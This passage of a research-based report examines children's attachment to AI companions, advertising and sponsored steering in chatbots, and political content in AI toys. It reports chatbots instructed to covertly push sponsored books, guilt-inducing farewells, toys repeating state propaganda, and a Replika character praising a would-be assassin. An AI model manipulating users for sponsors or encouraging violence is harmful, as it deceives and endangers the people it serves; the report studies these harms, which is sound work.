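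The researchers also looked for the pattern in individuals and found that 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while growing sadder about parting from it. Some of these people probably showed the pattern by chance, because ratings vary from week to week, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more useful. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, about one more did for every 11. The effect on an individual is modest, but it could add up to many people on a popular app.

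At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time. Forty-four percent did, about twice the odds for people whose only conversation with it had been a month earlier. But people did not say goodbye significantly more often to the relationship-seeking chatbots than to the relationship-avoiding ones, so some of the goodbyes may have been politeness after a long acquaintance.

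Most effects peaked when λ was 0.5, so more warmth did not always produce more attachment, and people liked the most intense version less. This is consistent with De Freitas's finding that people wanted to quit the app when a chatbot pleaded with them to stay. A company trying to maximise attachment would therefore probably settle on a moderately warm chatbot, which parents might find unobjectionable. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 already had a λ of about 0.28, and that models had become more relationship-seeking since 2023.

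A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot neither improved nor worsened people's emotional health, loneliness or social connections. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The gap was apparently because the politics group improved a little, not because talking about feelings did harm.

These results concern attachment more than trust. The measure of reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice, but it was self-reported. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested whether people would believe a false statement. Experiments on shopping and political opinions come closer to testing that. Someone who confides in a chatbot every day may plausibly become more likely to believe it, but these experiments do not establish that.

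### When heavy users do worse

In a four-week trial, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in different ways. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, according to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a related paper, explains that some used text, others a neutral voice and others a more engaging voice. The researchers also assigned some people personal conversations and others non-personal subjects, and let the rest choose their own.

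None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The trial did not assign anyone to be a heavy user, so this doesn't show that heavy use makes people lonely. People might well talk to ChatGPT more when they are already lonely.

Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using one was better or worse than using none. Its results may differ from those of Kirk and colleagues because their British trial was twice as large and changed the chatbot's manner more drastically. They also asked how people felt about their particular chatbot, and those feelings are probably easier to change in a month than a general tendency towards dependence.

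*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did include a group without a chatbot. The researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

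In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed chats that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were purely role-play. They found at least one behaviour associated with overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or becoming distressed about the chatbot, in 63% of the conversations, though these behaviours appeared in only about 10% of users' messages. There were visible signs of harm to users or their relationships in 10.5% of conversations.

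Behaviours that might worry a parent were far more common than detectable harm. But some harm would not appear in a chat log, since a person who has stopped seeing friends may not mention it. People willing to donate their conversations may also differ from those who are not.

### What teenagers report

Most teenagers who try a chatbot do not seem to have strong feelings about it. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) surveyed 303 students at five Belgian secondary schools in August and September 2023, a few months after Snapchat made its chatbot My AI free to all users. Seventy percent had sent it something. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), their average rating was 2.0 for how often it left them with positive feelings, such as happiness or inspiration, and 1.6 for negative feelings, such as distress.

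Younger students were more likely to have used My AI and reported more positive feelings afterwards. This might mean that younger teenagers are more receptive to chatbots, but they also tend to report more positive feelings in general. The survey counted anyone who had ever sent My AI a message as a user, so it mostly describes casual use of a new feature.

Posts on Reddit give a more vivid picture of the teenagers to whom chatbots matter. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,489 posts about AI companions from teenagers' forums with 139 from parents' forums. They used a language model to classify the posts and checked a sample by hand.

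| What the post discussed | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Using a companion for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using a companion for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Sexual content as a risk | 6% | 47% |

The researchers suggest that parents write about what they can see, such as a child chatting late into the night or sexual messages in a chat log. A conversation about a fight with a friend doesn't stand out in the same way. Only 3% of the parents' posts described using a companion together with the child, while 39% mentioned restrictions and 37% mentioned supervision.

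The reason may also simply be that parents often write on a forum because something has alarmed them, and few would start a thread about a helpful chat. The study also did not compare parents with their own children. Still, dependence was the risk teenagers mentioned most in their posts, so adults are not the only ones who worry about it.

Namvarpour and colleagues searched more widely, across 260 Reddit communities, and analysed quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model judged relevant to teenagers. Writers described companions as a source of comfort and a place to explore their identity, but also as replacing friends and disrupting schoolwork. Some grieved when a company changed a model or a service went down.

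Many of these writers knew they were talking to software but still felt guilt or obligation toward it. This is some of the first evidence that young people can have the feelings that guilt-inducing farewells would exploit. It is also a reason to doubt that reminding children a chatbot is not human will be enough to prevent attachment.

The posts cannot show how common these experiences are. The researchers selected posts partly by looking for words associated with attachment, distress and overuse, and told the language model to prioritise quotations about dependence. A teenager who used Character.AI for a month and got bored would probably not have written a post that met these criteria. The language model also inferred which posts came from teenagers, and nobody verified the writers' ages.

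### Whether distress comes before dependence

Several surveys have found that distressed teenagers are more attached to chatbots. A Danish study of high-school students, described by Vanhoffelen and colleagues, found that those who had supportive social conversations with chatbots were lonelier than non-users. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents*, surveyed 1,622 Chinese junior high school students and found that more anxious students were more emotionally dependent on chatbots.

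In the Chinese data, anxiety was only weakly correlated with dependence (0.146), so differences in anxiety accounted for only about 2% of the differences in dependence. Narcissistic traits, such as a strong need for attention and approval, had a stronger correlation with dependence (0.301). Anxiety may be one reason some teenagers become dependent, but it would be a poor way to identify which ones.

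Surveys like these measure everything at the same time, so they cannot show what came first. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that most were of this kind and that more than half involved university students.

Such surveys can mislead. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 children at a school are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely children try a companion app, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose also that the app has no effect on any of them. Of the 160 users, 80 will be lonely, or half. Of the 840 children who do not use the app, 120 will be lonely, or 14%. A survey would find that users are more than three times as likely to be lonely as non-users, only because lonely children were more likely to try the app.

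The same selection can make a useless app look helpful. Children may turn to a companion in an especially bad week, and many bad weeks are followed by better ones. If a quarter of the 80 lonely users would have felt better by the next month anyway, 20 of them could sincerely say the app had helped.

Following the same children over time can help show whether distress comes before dependence. Vanhoffelen and colleagues describe one such study of adolescents, by Huang and colleagues (2024). Mental health problems predicted stronger motives to use AI for company and escape, and these motives predicted dependence. This suggests that distress can come first, and that why a teenager uses a chatbot may matter more than whether they use one. It does not rule out that dependence then makes some teenagers feel worse.

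Two studies, each lasting about a year, suggest that seeking companionship from chatbots and wellbeing may affect each other. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* (2026), Hedrih reports on adults from four English-speaking countries. Lonelier people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so may have made them lonelier over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who continued to use chatbots for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with other people.

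These studies are better evidence than a single survey, but an event between the two surveys could still affect both chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone whose friend moves away in the spring, for example, may talk to chatbots more and feel worse by the summer. In the Character.AI study, nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically, but they could not know how the missing users were doing. A quarter of those who did return had stopped using chatbots altogether, so companion apps are not inescapable for everyone.

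### Relief from loneliness and practice for hard conversations

Many people feel better after talking to a companion. In a week-long study described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily conversation with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell in the comparison group, perhaps because people found the researchers' daily check-ins supportive. The chatbot group was significantly less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days. So the chatbot probably caused some of the relief, but a study without a comparison group would have exaggerated its effect.

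Chatbots may give short-term relief even though the longer trials found no lasting benefits. Kirk and colleagues found that people's mood was better after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a colder one, although this advantage faded over the month. For a child who is upset at 11pm, feeling better until morning has some value, even if she is just as lonely a month later.

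In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 52 university students in Singapore spend five evenings talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five evenings writing a journal, in random order. Students saw AI as more empathetic after the week with ChatGPT, but their self-esteem was higher after the week of journaling. The researchers did not measure self-esteem at the start, so journaling may have raised it or ChatGPT may have lowered it.

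The evidence of benefits is strongest for chatbots designed to deliver mental health treatment. Li and colleagues found good evidence that some of these products improve symptoms in the short term, but only emerging evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness for long. Another review, *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)*, found some short-term improvements among adolescents, but it was unclear whether they lasted. Most of the AI tools it covered supported human care instead of replacing it, so the results do not easily apply to a teenager who uses Character.AI on their own.

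*Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* describes REALbot, a support chatbot designed for LGBTQ+ teenagers in rural parts of the United States, who may have few people to confide in. Twenty people aged 14 to 19 used it for a week and liked it, typically sending about 30 messages. Their feelings of isolation and depression did not change significantly, but a study this small and short could easily have missed an improvement.

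Chatbots may also help children prepare for difficult conversations with people. Parents and teenagers both describe this use, and some companion users in Robb and Mann's survey said they had used this practice in real life. A child can rehearse an apology repeatedly without being laughed at. But practicing with a chatbot that always responds kindly may not prepare the child well for a friend who is still angry.

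Kim and colleagues' relational transcript ends with the student deciding to tell the group that being ignored had hurt. Researchers could test whether rehearsing such a conversation helps by having some children practise it with a chatbot and others with an adult or on paper. They could then ask which children had the real conversation and how it turned out.

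## Selling to children through conversation, 2023 to 2026

A child who rehearses an apology with a chatbot is using a product that costs money to run, and the company behind it has to recover that money somehow. Suppose that Mia asks Juno about her skin. The company can profit from that conversation in four ways:

- It can charge Mia directly, through a subscription or a virtual currency.
- It can show her an advert for a cleanser below Juno's reply.
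- It can use what she said to choose the adverts she sees elsewhere, such as in her social media feed.
- It can have Juno recommend a cleanser whose maker has paid, which is sponsored steering.

Mia would know that she had bought a subscription, and she would probably recognise a boxed advert. She would struggle to connect an advert in her feed with something she told Juno last week. If Juno praised the cleanser, she would have almost no way to tell whether it was advertising.

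Much of the public record on these practices comes from *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report for the Center for Digital Democracy. The Center was one of the groups that complained about My Friend Cayla's Disney lines. Kopp examined nine technology companies between April and June 2026 and rated how certain each finding was. She concludes that seven definitely or probably put adverts in AI chats, use chats to target adverts, or both. Her evidence is firmest for Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. She is less certain about Google, xAI and Snap, though Snap confirms on its own pages that it puts adverts in AI chats and uses chats to target adverts.

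### Subscriptions and virtual currency

Replika relies mainly on subscriptions and has about two million monthly users. Character.AI also sells subscriptions, and in December 2025 it introduced a virtual currency called Charms. Revenues are small for the technology industry. Kopp cites estimates that companion apps earned $82 million in the first half of 2025 and that Character.AI's annual revenue would reach $50 million by the end of that year.

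Charging users gives a company a reason to make Juno hard to give up, but no particular reason to change Mia's opinion of a cleanser. Juno would therefore be promoting itself. A character that hinted at a secret it could share only with subscribers would be selling subscriptions, even though no outside brand had paid. Virtual gifts in companion apps work similarly.

A virtual currency can also make spending harder to follow, because the child sees prices in tokens instead of dollars. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s a month before it launched its currency, Charms, so teenagers who give their real age cannot spend Charms on it. Kopp records no separate age rule for the currency.

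### Adverts beside the chat

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing adverts below ChatGPT's answers for Americans on its Free and Go plans. Within about six weeks the adverts were earning money at a rate of $100 million a year, close to the $120 million that analysts had expected all companion apps to earn in 2025. OpenAI brought the adverts to the UK in June.

OpenAI says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. But it uses current and past conversations, along with ChatGPT's saved memories, to choose which adverts a person sees. This setting is on by default in the United States, while users in the UK and the EU have to opt in. OpenAI also keeps adverts out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, which should exclude many of the conversations in which a child is most upset.

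In January 2026, OpenAI promised that during its test it would not show adverts to users who said they were under 18 or whom its software predicted were under 18. Kopp points out that the promise covers only the test, and that nobody outside OpenAI has checked how often the age prediction is wrong. A 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT much like a 20-year-old could easily see adverts. Microsoft has a weaker rule for its Copilot chatbot, which can show adverts on children's accounts but does not personalise them.

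Snapchat's My AI is a more telling case because it is closer to a companion and teenagers use it heavily. Common Sense Media's review, *My AI*, notes that the chatbot describes itself as a virtual friend. The chatbot also carries adverts. In an example from Snap's *Ads in My AI*, a user who asks who makes the best electric guitar might see a "sponsored" section for a guitar maker. When Snap judges that a question has commercial intent, it sends the question to an advertising partner, along with the user's country, language, phone type and IP address, and whether the user is under 18.

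Snap does not specify what the partner does with that last piece of information. The partner might show teenagers no adverts, or it might show them different ones. Microsoft, one of the partners, made the plainest promise. When it started supplying sponsored links for My AI in 2023, it said they would not appear to anyone under 18. That promise covers only Microsoft's links, and it depends on Snap knowing the user's real age.

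Character.AI added adverts to its app in 2025. It is one of the few dedicated companion apps known to carry them, but Kopp says the extent of advertising across companion apps "remains unclear". Her company-by-company review covered general-purpose chatbots and chatbots built into other platforms, so it would not have found much advertising in companion apps even if such advertising were common.

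Companies have a reason to want these placements. Microsoft tells advertisers that people click on adverts in Copilot 73% more often than on adverts in ordinary search. But Microsoft sells this advertising space, and people who ask a chatbot about a product may already be closer to buying it. The figure also covers users in general, so it is weak evidence about teenagers.

### What a child tells the chatbot, used elsewhere

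Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the adverts and other content they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might later see adverts for boots. Meta excludes sensitive subjects such as health, religion, politics and sexual orientation, but Americans cannot opt out. As of June 2026, Meta had not put adverts inside the chatbot itself.

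Meta lets advertisers use only age and location to target users it knows are under 18. Kopp concludes that these users' chats should therefore not affect which adverts they see. This protection is stronger than anything Snap promises American teenagers, but it fails for a 14-year-old who told Instagram she was 19, because Meta would treat her chats like any adult's. Parents can also set up WhatsApp accounts without Meta AI or adverts for children under 13.

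The rule also covers only adverts. Meta uses chats to personalise ordinary content too, which includes much of what sells to teenagers, such as an influencer's video about her skincare routine. Solarova and colleagues found that such videos on TikTok matched children's interests, even though formal adverts did not. Nobody has shown that Meta's use of chats has the same result, but a restriction on adverts would not prevent it.

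Snap also uses My AI to choose adverts. According to Snap's *My AI*, the company keeps what users send the chatbot until they delete it, and uses it to personalise their experience, "including ads". According to its advertising page, Snap guesses users' interests partly from their activity with My AI, and gives those guesses a high weight when choosing adverts. Parents can switch My AI off and see whether their child has used it, but they cannot read the conversations.

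Snap's limits on personalised advertising to teenagers depend on where they live. In the EU, the UK, Norway and Switzerland, it does not use guesses about the interests of 13- to 17-year-olds to personalise their adverts. *Snapchat clarifies activity tracking for personalising ads* (Naidu, 2026) reports that the company spelled this out in its privacy policy in April 2026. Snap describes no equivalent limit for American teenagers. If a British teenager and an American teenager told My AI the same thing about their skin, only the American might see different adverts as a result.

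### When the recommendation itself is for sale

The clearest real example of sponsored steering is Walmart's shopping chatbot, Sparky, where the company began testing paid recommendations in late 2025. A customer who asks for a good protein powder may get a reply naming a brand that paid for the mention, with a button to add the product to the basket. Walmart told investors that Sparky's users place orders about 35% larger than other customers do. This does not show that Sparky persuaded them to buy more, because people with long shopping lists may be more likely to ask for help.

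Customers presumably expect a shop's chatbot to sell them things, but Mia does not expect this of Juno. There is no public evidence that advertisers pay any companion app for its characters' recommendations. Elon Musk announced in August 2025 that his company xAI would put paid placements in replies from Grok, a chatbot that also has companion characters, but Kopp found no confirmation that it had done so by June 2026.

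Brands have also started running their own chatbots on platforms that children use. Snap's April 2026 announcement, *The Future of Ads Is Conversational*, introduced AI Sponsored Snaps, which let users chat with a brand's AI agent. These agents appear in the same part of the app as messages from friends. The first partner was the credit bureau Experian, whose agent answers questions about money and points people towards particular loans and credit cards. Kopp writes that a light-grey "Ad" label is the only sign that the conversation is an advert.

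Snap places sponsored messages outside the main chat list for under-18s in the EU, Norway, Switzerland and Israel. It makes no such promise for other countries, so teenagers there may see ordinary sponsored messages among those from their friends. It is unclear whether they can also receive the new AI versions.

Other branded characters have reached much younger children. In late 2024, more than a million people in 43 markets talked to Coca-Cola's AI Santa Claus within three weeks. Users officially had to be at least 13, but Coca-Cola and Microsoft promoted it with descriptions of giggling children. In May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader who could talk with players to its game *Fortnite*. The company required parental permission for under-13s but did not enforce this effectively at launch. Like Hello Barbie, these characters promote a brand by being enjoyable company. Children can see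 that Santa is holding a Coke without any persuasion knowledge, but they may not think of the conversation as an advert.

A brand can also influence a chatbot without paying its owner. Marketing agencies now write web pages designed for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimisation. In one experiment that Kopp cites, adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page made it up to 40% more visible in AI answers. If Juno could search the web, it might recommend a cleanser because of such a page, and the company running Juno would not know.

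Kopp predicts that a companion that had learned a teenager's insecurities over weeks could sell to the teenager more effectively than any traditional advert. Kopp's documents show that companies have the data and the advertising systems, and in some cases already combine them, but they don't measure how much more a child buys as a result.

### An experiment with e-books

The best evidence that sponsored steering works comes from adults. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and someone who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

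The researchers divided people into five groups of about 400:

- One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first.
- Another used a chatbot that also showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- A third used a chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
- A fourth used the same persuasive chatbot, but got a warning that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on them.
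- The last group used a chatbot with instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The instructions resemble the hidden line that a company could add to Juno's persona, and they didn't require retraining the models. The researchers used five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences in how persuasive they were.

Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score below is the average share of correct guesses per person, counting people who noticed nothing as zero.

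| What people used | Chose a sponsored book, per 1,000 | Extra compared with search | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 224 | – | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 268 | 44 | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 612 | 388 | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and label | 555 | 331 | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 407 | 183 | 9.5% |

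The small difference between search and the neutral chatbot could easily be chance, so shopping through conversation had little effect by itself. But instructing the chatbot to persuade moved nearly four people in ten to a book they probably would not have chosen through search.

Most people who used the openly persuasive chatbot did not notice it steering them, and only 223 of every 1,000 reported any steering. At least 389 of every 1,000 picked a sponsored book without reporting any. Those who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot was pushing.

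Telling the chatbot to hide its intent made it harder to catch but much less effective, and the imaginary sponsor lost about 205 choices per 1,000. A company would accept that loss only if it expected to lose a lot by being caught. A companion app company might expect this, since a child who felt her chatbot friend had been selling to her could leave for good.

#### How the chatbots did it

Salvi and colleagues compared how each chatbot described sponsored and other books. The persuasive chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book in glowing terms and wrote about 67 more words on it. It often explained why the book suited that reader, but outright lies were rare.

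Praise was so common that its effect is hard to isolate. In conversations where people chose sponsored books, the chatbot tended to have raised doubts about the alternatives or described them flatly. These tactics are harder to spot than a gushing recommendation. If Juno told Mia that one cleanser was "fine, I suppose" and moved on, she would be unlikely to see that as advertising for another. The researchers did not control which tactics the chatbot used, so this part of the study shows only an association.

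#### How much it would matter in a real shop

After choosing, people could keep the book or take one dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no clear differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues argue from this that the persuaded people must have really wanted their books. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost about $7, and a choice they cared so little about may have been easy to change.

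The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and let people choose again. In each group that had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping a sponsored book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept one. The share hardly changed in the search group. People seem to have minded being steered by a chatbot more than by a list of search results, though most still kept the book.

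Two features of the experiment could make the effect larger than it would be in ordinary life. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas a real shopper can read reviews or ask a friend. Participants also chose only which book to have, not whether to spend money. On the other hand, the sponsored books were chosen at random. A real advertiser would pay to reach the people most likely to want its product, which might make steering more effective.

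The whole task took about 11 minutes. Nobody had a relationship with the chatbot, nobody had confided in it, and nobody was under 18.

### Whether a label would help

The choice of sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 55.5% when the chatbot showed a "Sponsored" label and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, because with groups of this size the true effect could be anything from nothing to a reduction of about 12 percentage points. The comparison is also a little less reliable because the researchers tested the labelled chatbot a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited people.

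Still, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book after being warned that the chatbot would promote some books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. A label identifies the sponsored product but doesn't mark the sentences that promote it. The chatbot occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One had no adverts, another slipped product recommendations into its replies, and the third did the same but labelled them as adverts. Half of the people who got labelled adverts did not notice any advertising. Many people also preferred the replies with adverts, calling them friendlier and more helpful, although the adverts made the chatbot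 slightly worse at many of the tasks.

A label that identifies a chatbot as AI may work better if it also discloses the chatbot's intent to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared the two versions in an experiment with 1,500 people. Only the version that disclosed intent made people more alert to persuasion, and it reduced the chatbot's influence on their opinions by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment dealt with public issues, not shopping, so the disclosure might have a different effect on someone choosing a book or a cleanser.

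These results do not necessarily conflict. In both experiments, people who received a fuller warning were somewhat less persuaded, but the chatbot probably kept much of its influence. For children, the Dutch study of a sponsored YouTube video gives further reason for caution.

### Whether weeks of contact make selling easier

The little direct evidence available does not clearly show that chatbots become better at selling as people get to know them. For *Persuasive agents*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Ischen (2022) had people talk repeatedly to a brand's chatbot over three weeks. On three occasions, she measured their trust in the chatbot, their opinion of the brand and their intention to buy from it. All three measures started moderately high and changed little.

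Trust seemed to have a delayed effect. People who trusted the chatbot more after two weeks liked the brand more a week later, but were not more likely to say they would buy from it.

The study is not a close match for a companion app. The chatbots predated ChatGPT and were much less fluent, and a brand has little reason to make its assistant ask how someone's day went. Ischen also notes that her participants may have kept coming back because she rewarded them for it. Perhaps most importantly, participants knew from the start that they were talking to a brand, so three weeks of contact could not build the kind of trust that a companion might later exploit.

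She also found, across several experiments, that chatbots were no more persuasive overall than interactive websites, which agrees with the weak result for the neutral chatbot in the e-book study. But people who saw a chatbot as more human-like tended to like the brand more and to be more willing to buy. Companion characters may therefore have an advantage over shopping assistants.

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants formed something like a relationship with the chatbot, but the chatbot never tried to sell them anything. No known study has let people grow attached to a chatbot and then had it recommend a product.

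Familiarity could also work against the seller, because someone who talks to the same character every night has many chances to notice that it keeps mentioning one brand. Salvi and colleagues accept that repeated use might make people either more trusting or more sceptical.

### What is known about children's purchases

No known study shows that a companion chatbot has changed what a child buys, and no known experiment has repeated the e-book study with children or teenagers. It is documented that companies advertise around chatbots children use and that some turn conversations into data for adverts. The finding that steering can change choices comes from research on adults, and applying it to children is a reasonable inference.

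There is good reason to expect some effect on teenagers. Like Mia's question about cleansers, choosing a book from a long catalogue has no obvious right answer. Most of the adults didn't notice the steering, and children would probably find it even harder to spot. If even a tenth of the extra 388 choices per 1,000 appeared among teenagers, a brand would gain about 39 customers from every 1,000 conversations.

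But a chatbot's recommendation is only one influence on what a teenager buys. Mia has limited pocket money, her parents buy much of what she uses, and she may care more about what her classmates have than about what Juno recommends. Many companies also try not to show adverts to users they believe are under 18. This may reduce the number of children affected, but it doesn't protect those who have lied about their age.

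Younger children usually need a parent to buy things for them, but a voice assistant can let them order directly. Amazon's Echo devices have voice purchasing on by default and charge the account holder's card. A child who cannot yet read can ask for a toy and order it in the same conversation, unless a parent has set a code, limited purchases to recognised voices or turned on the children's mode.

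## Political influence through conversation, 2024 to 2026

Testers have found AI toys that repeat a government's position. If a toy tells a child that Taiwan belongs to China, the parents are less likely to notice than if it orders something, which they will probably notice when the parcel arrives. Large experiments have established that a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot can change adults' political opinions, but no known study has measured whether a chatbot changed a child's.

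### Toys that repeat an official position

Miiloo, a plush toy from the Chinese company Miriat, was one of the top cheap results for "AI toy for kids" on Amazon when NBC News tested it in December 2025. Raicu reports in *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti* that when NBC's testers asked whether Taiwan is a country, the toy repeatedly lowered its voice and called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China", adding that this was an established fact. Taiwan has its own elected government and its status is disputed, so the toy was presenting one side's position as settled.

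Chinese censors have long suppressed the joke that President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, reports that when someone asked Miiloo why Xi looks like the character, the toy called the question "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful". He writes that Miiloo runs on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

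The evidence is more detailed for a toy sold in China. The company behind Talking Tom, a cartoon cat from a popular series of phone games, now sells the cat as an AI companion. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, obtained records of hundreds of questions that the company's testers had asked the toy. Most were things a child might ask, such as how to spell "elephant". But the testers also told several versions of the toy, on several dates, that they thought Xi Jinping was autocratic.

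In one reply, the toy said this was completely wrong, listed Xi's achievements and suggested talking about something happier. It said Tibet had been part of China since ancient times. When a tester mentioned the Tiananmen incident, in which the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, the toy did not reply.

### How a toy comes to give these answers

The language model had probably learned the official position before it reached the toy, so the toy company did not need to write these lines. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must file their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Talking Tom's maker works with West Lake Xinchen, whose main model apparently completed this filing in December 2023. The regulator's safety standards prioritise "core socialist values", which limits what a chatbot can say about the political system or China's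 borders.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a newer national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, describes the checks in more detail. It sets basic safety requirements for generative AI and took effect in November 2025. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the standard is recommended, not mandatory. It lists 31 categories of risk and calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords and at least 2,000 test questions. A 2024 forerunner, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, also included a separate set of questions for testing when a model refuses to answer.

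Keyword filters can stop an answer even after the model has written it. When a tester said "Taiwanese separatists" to Talking Tom, the model produced a reply but the toy never spoke it. Questions about the war in Ukraine, and about islands that both China and Japan claim, failed with a code meaning they had not been reviewed. The China Media Project infers that these questions probably contained sensitive keywords. Such a filter may also explain why the toy defended Xi but was silent about Tiananmen.

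The company then tests the finished toy and adjusts the model if an answer is unsuitable. In these tests, adults repeatedly tell a toy cat that Xi is a dictator.

These records are good evidence of intent, since people at the company chose the questions and assessed the answers. They may only have wanted to avoid trouble with the regulator, but the rules themselves are plainly meant to control what chatbots say about politics. Intent is harder to infer from a toy sold in the United States. A company that builds a toy on DeepSeek's model also gets the model's answers about Taiwan, and may never have thought about politics. NBC's test did not establish that anyone wanted American children to hear what Miiloo said about politics.

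The tests also do not show how many children have heard such answers. Spichak cites an estimate that companies sold 22 million AI toys worldwide in 2025, but NBC's testers asked about Taiwan on purpose, and a four-year-old is more likely to ask for a story. Avoiding a question could affect more children than answering with propaganda does, because a child who gets no answer about Tiananmen may move on to another subject.

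In The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story*, the bioethicist Łukasz Kamieński writes that the toy company FoloToy offers to give its devices a parent's voice, so a child could hear propaganda from a toy that sounds like her mother. He does not claim that this has happened.

Some political content in toys is unsuitable for young children without being propaganda. NBC tested more toys in November 2026, including a plush cat called Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, which retailers sold for children as young as three. Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports that it described two real atrocities in graphic detail, the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and a Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners. A toy company that wants to avoid this has to block some political subjects, so a filter alone is not evidence of censorship. Evidence would have to come from which subjects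 the filter blocks and whether the remaining answers favour one side.

### Extremist characters

Users of companion platforms can create political characters without any involvement from a government or the company. In January 2024, Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who independently reviews Britain's terrorism laws, described talking to several characters on Character.AI, which was then open to teenagers. One posed as a senior leader of Islamic State, praised the group and tried to recruit him. Hall was an adult and had gone looking for such characters, so his test is evidence that a teenager could have found one, but not that any teenager did or would have been persuaded.

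The best-known case of violence after conversations with a companion chatbot involved a young adult, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika character called Sarai. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed.

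The court also heard that Chail was seriously mentally ill, and that he had applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family before he began talking to Sarai. The chatbot encouraged a plan that already existed, which is alarming but different from giving someone an extremist belief. Nobody can know whether he would have stayed at home if Sarai had told him to.

### What a few minutes of argument do to adults

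The evidence that chatbots can change political opinions is much stronger for ordinary adults. Hause Lin and colleagues published a set of election experiments in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of them. Each conversation had only three rounds of messages. The researchers ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, and before a vote in Massachusetts on legalising psychedelic drugs.

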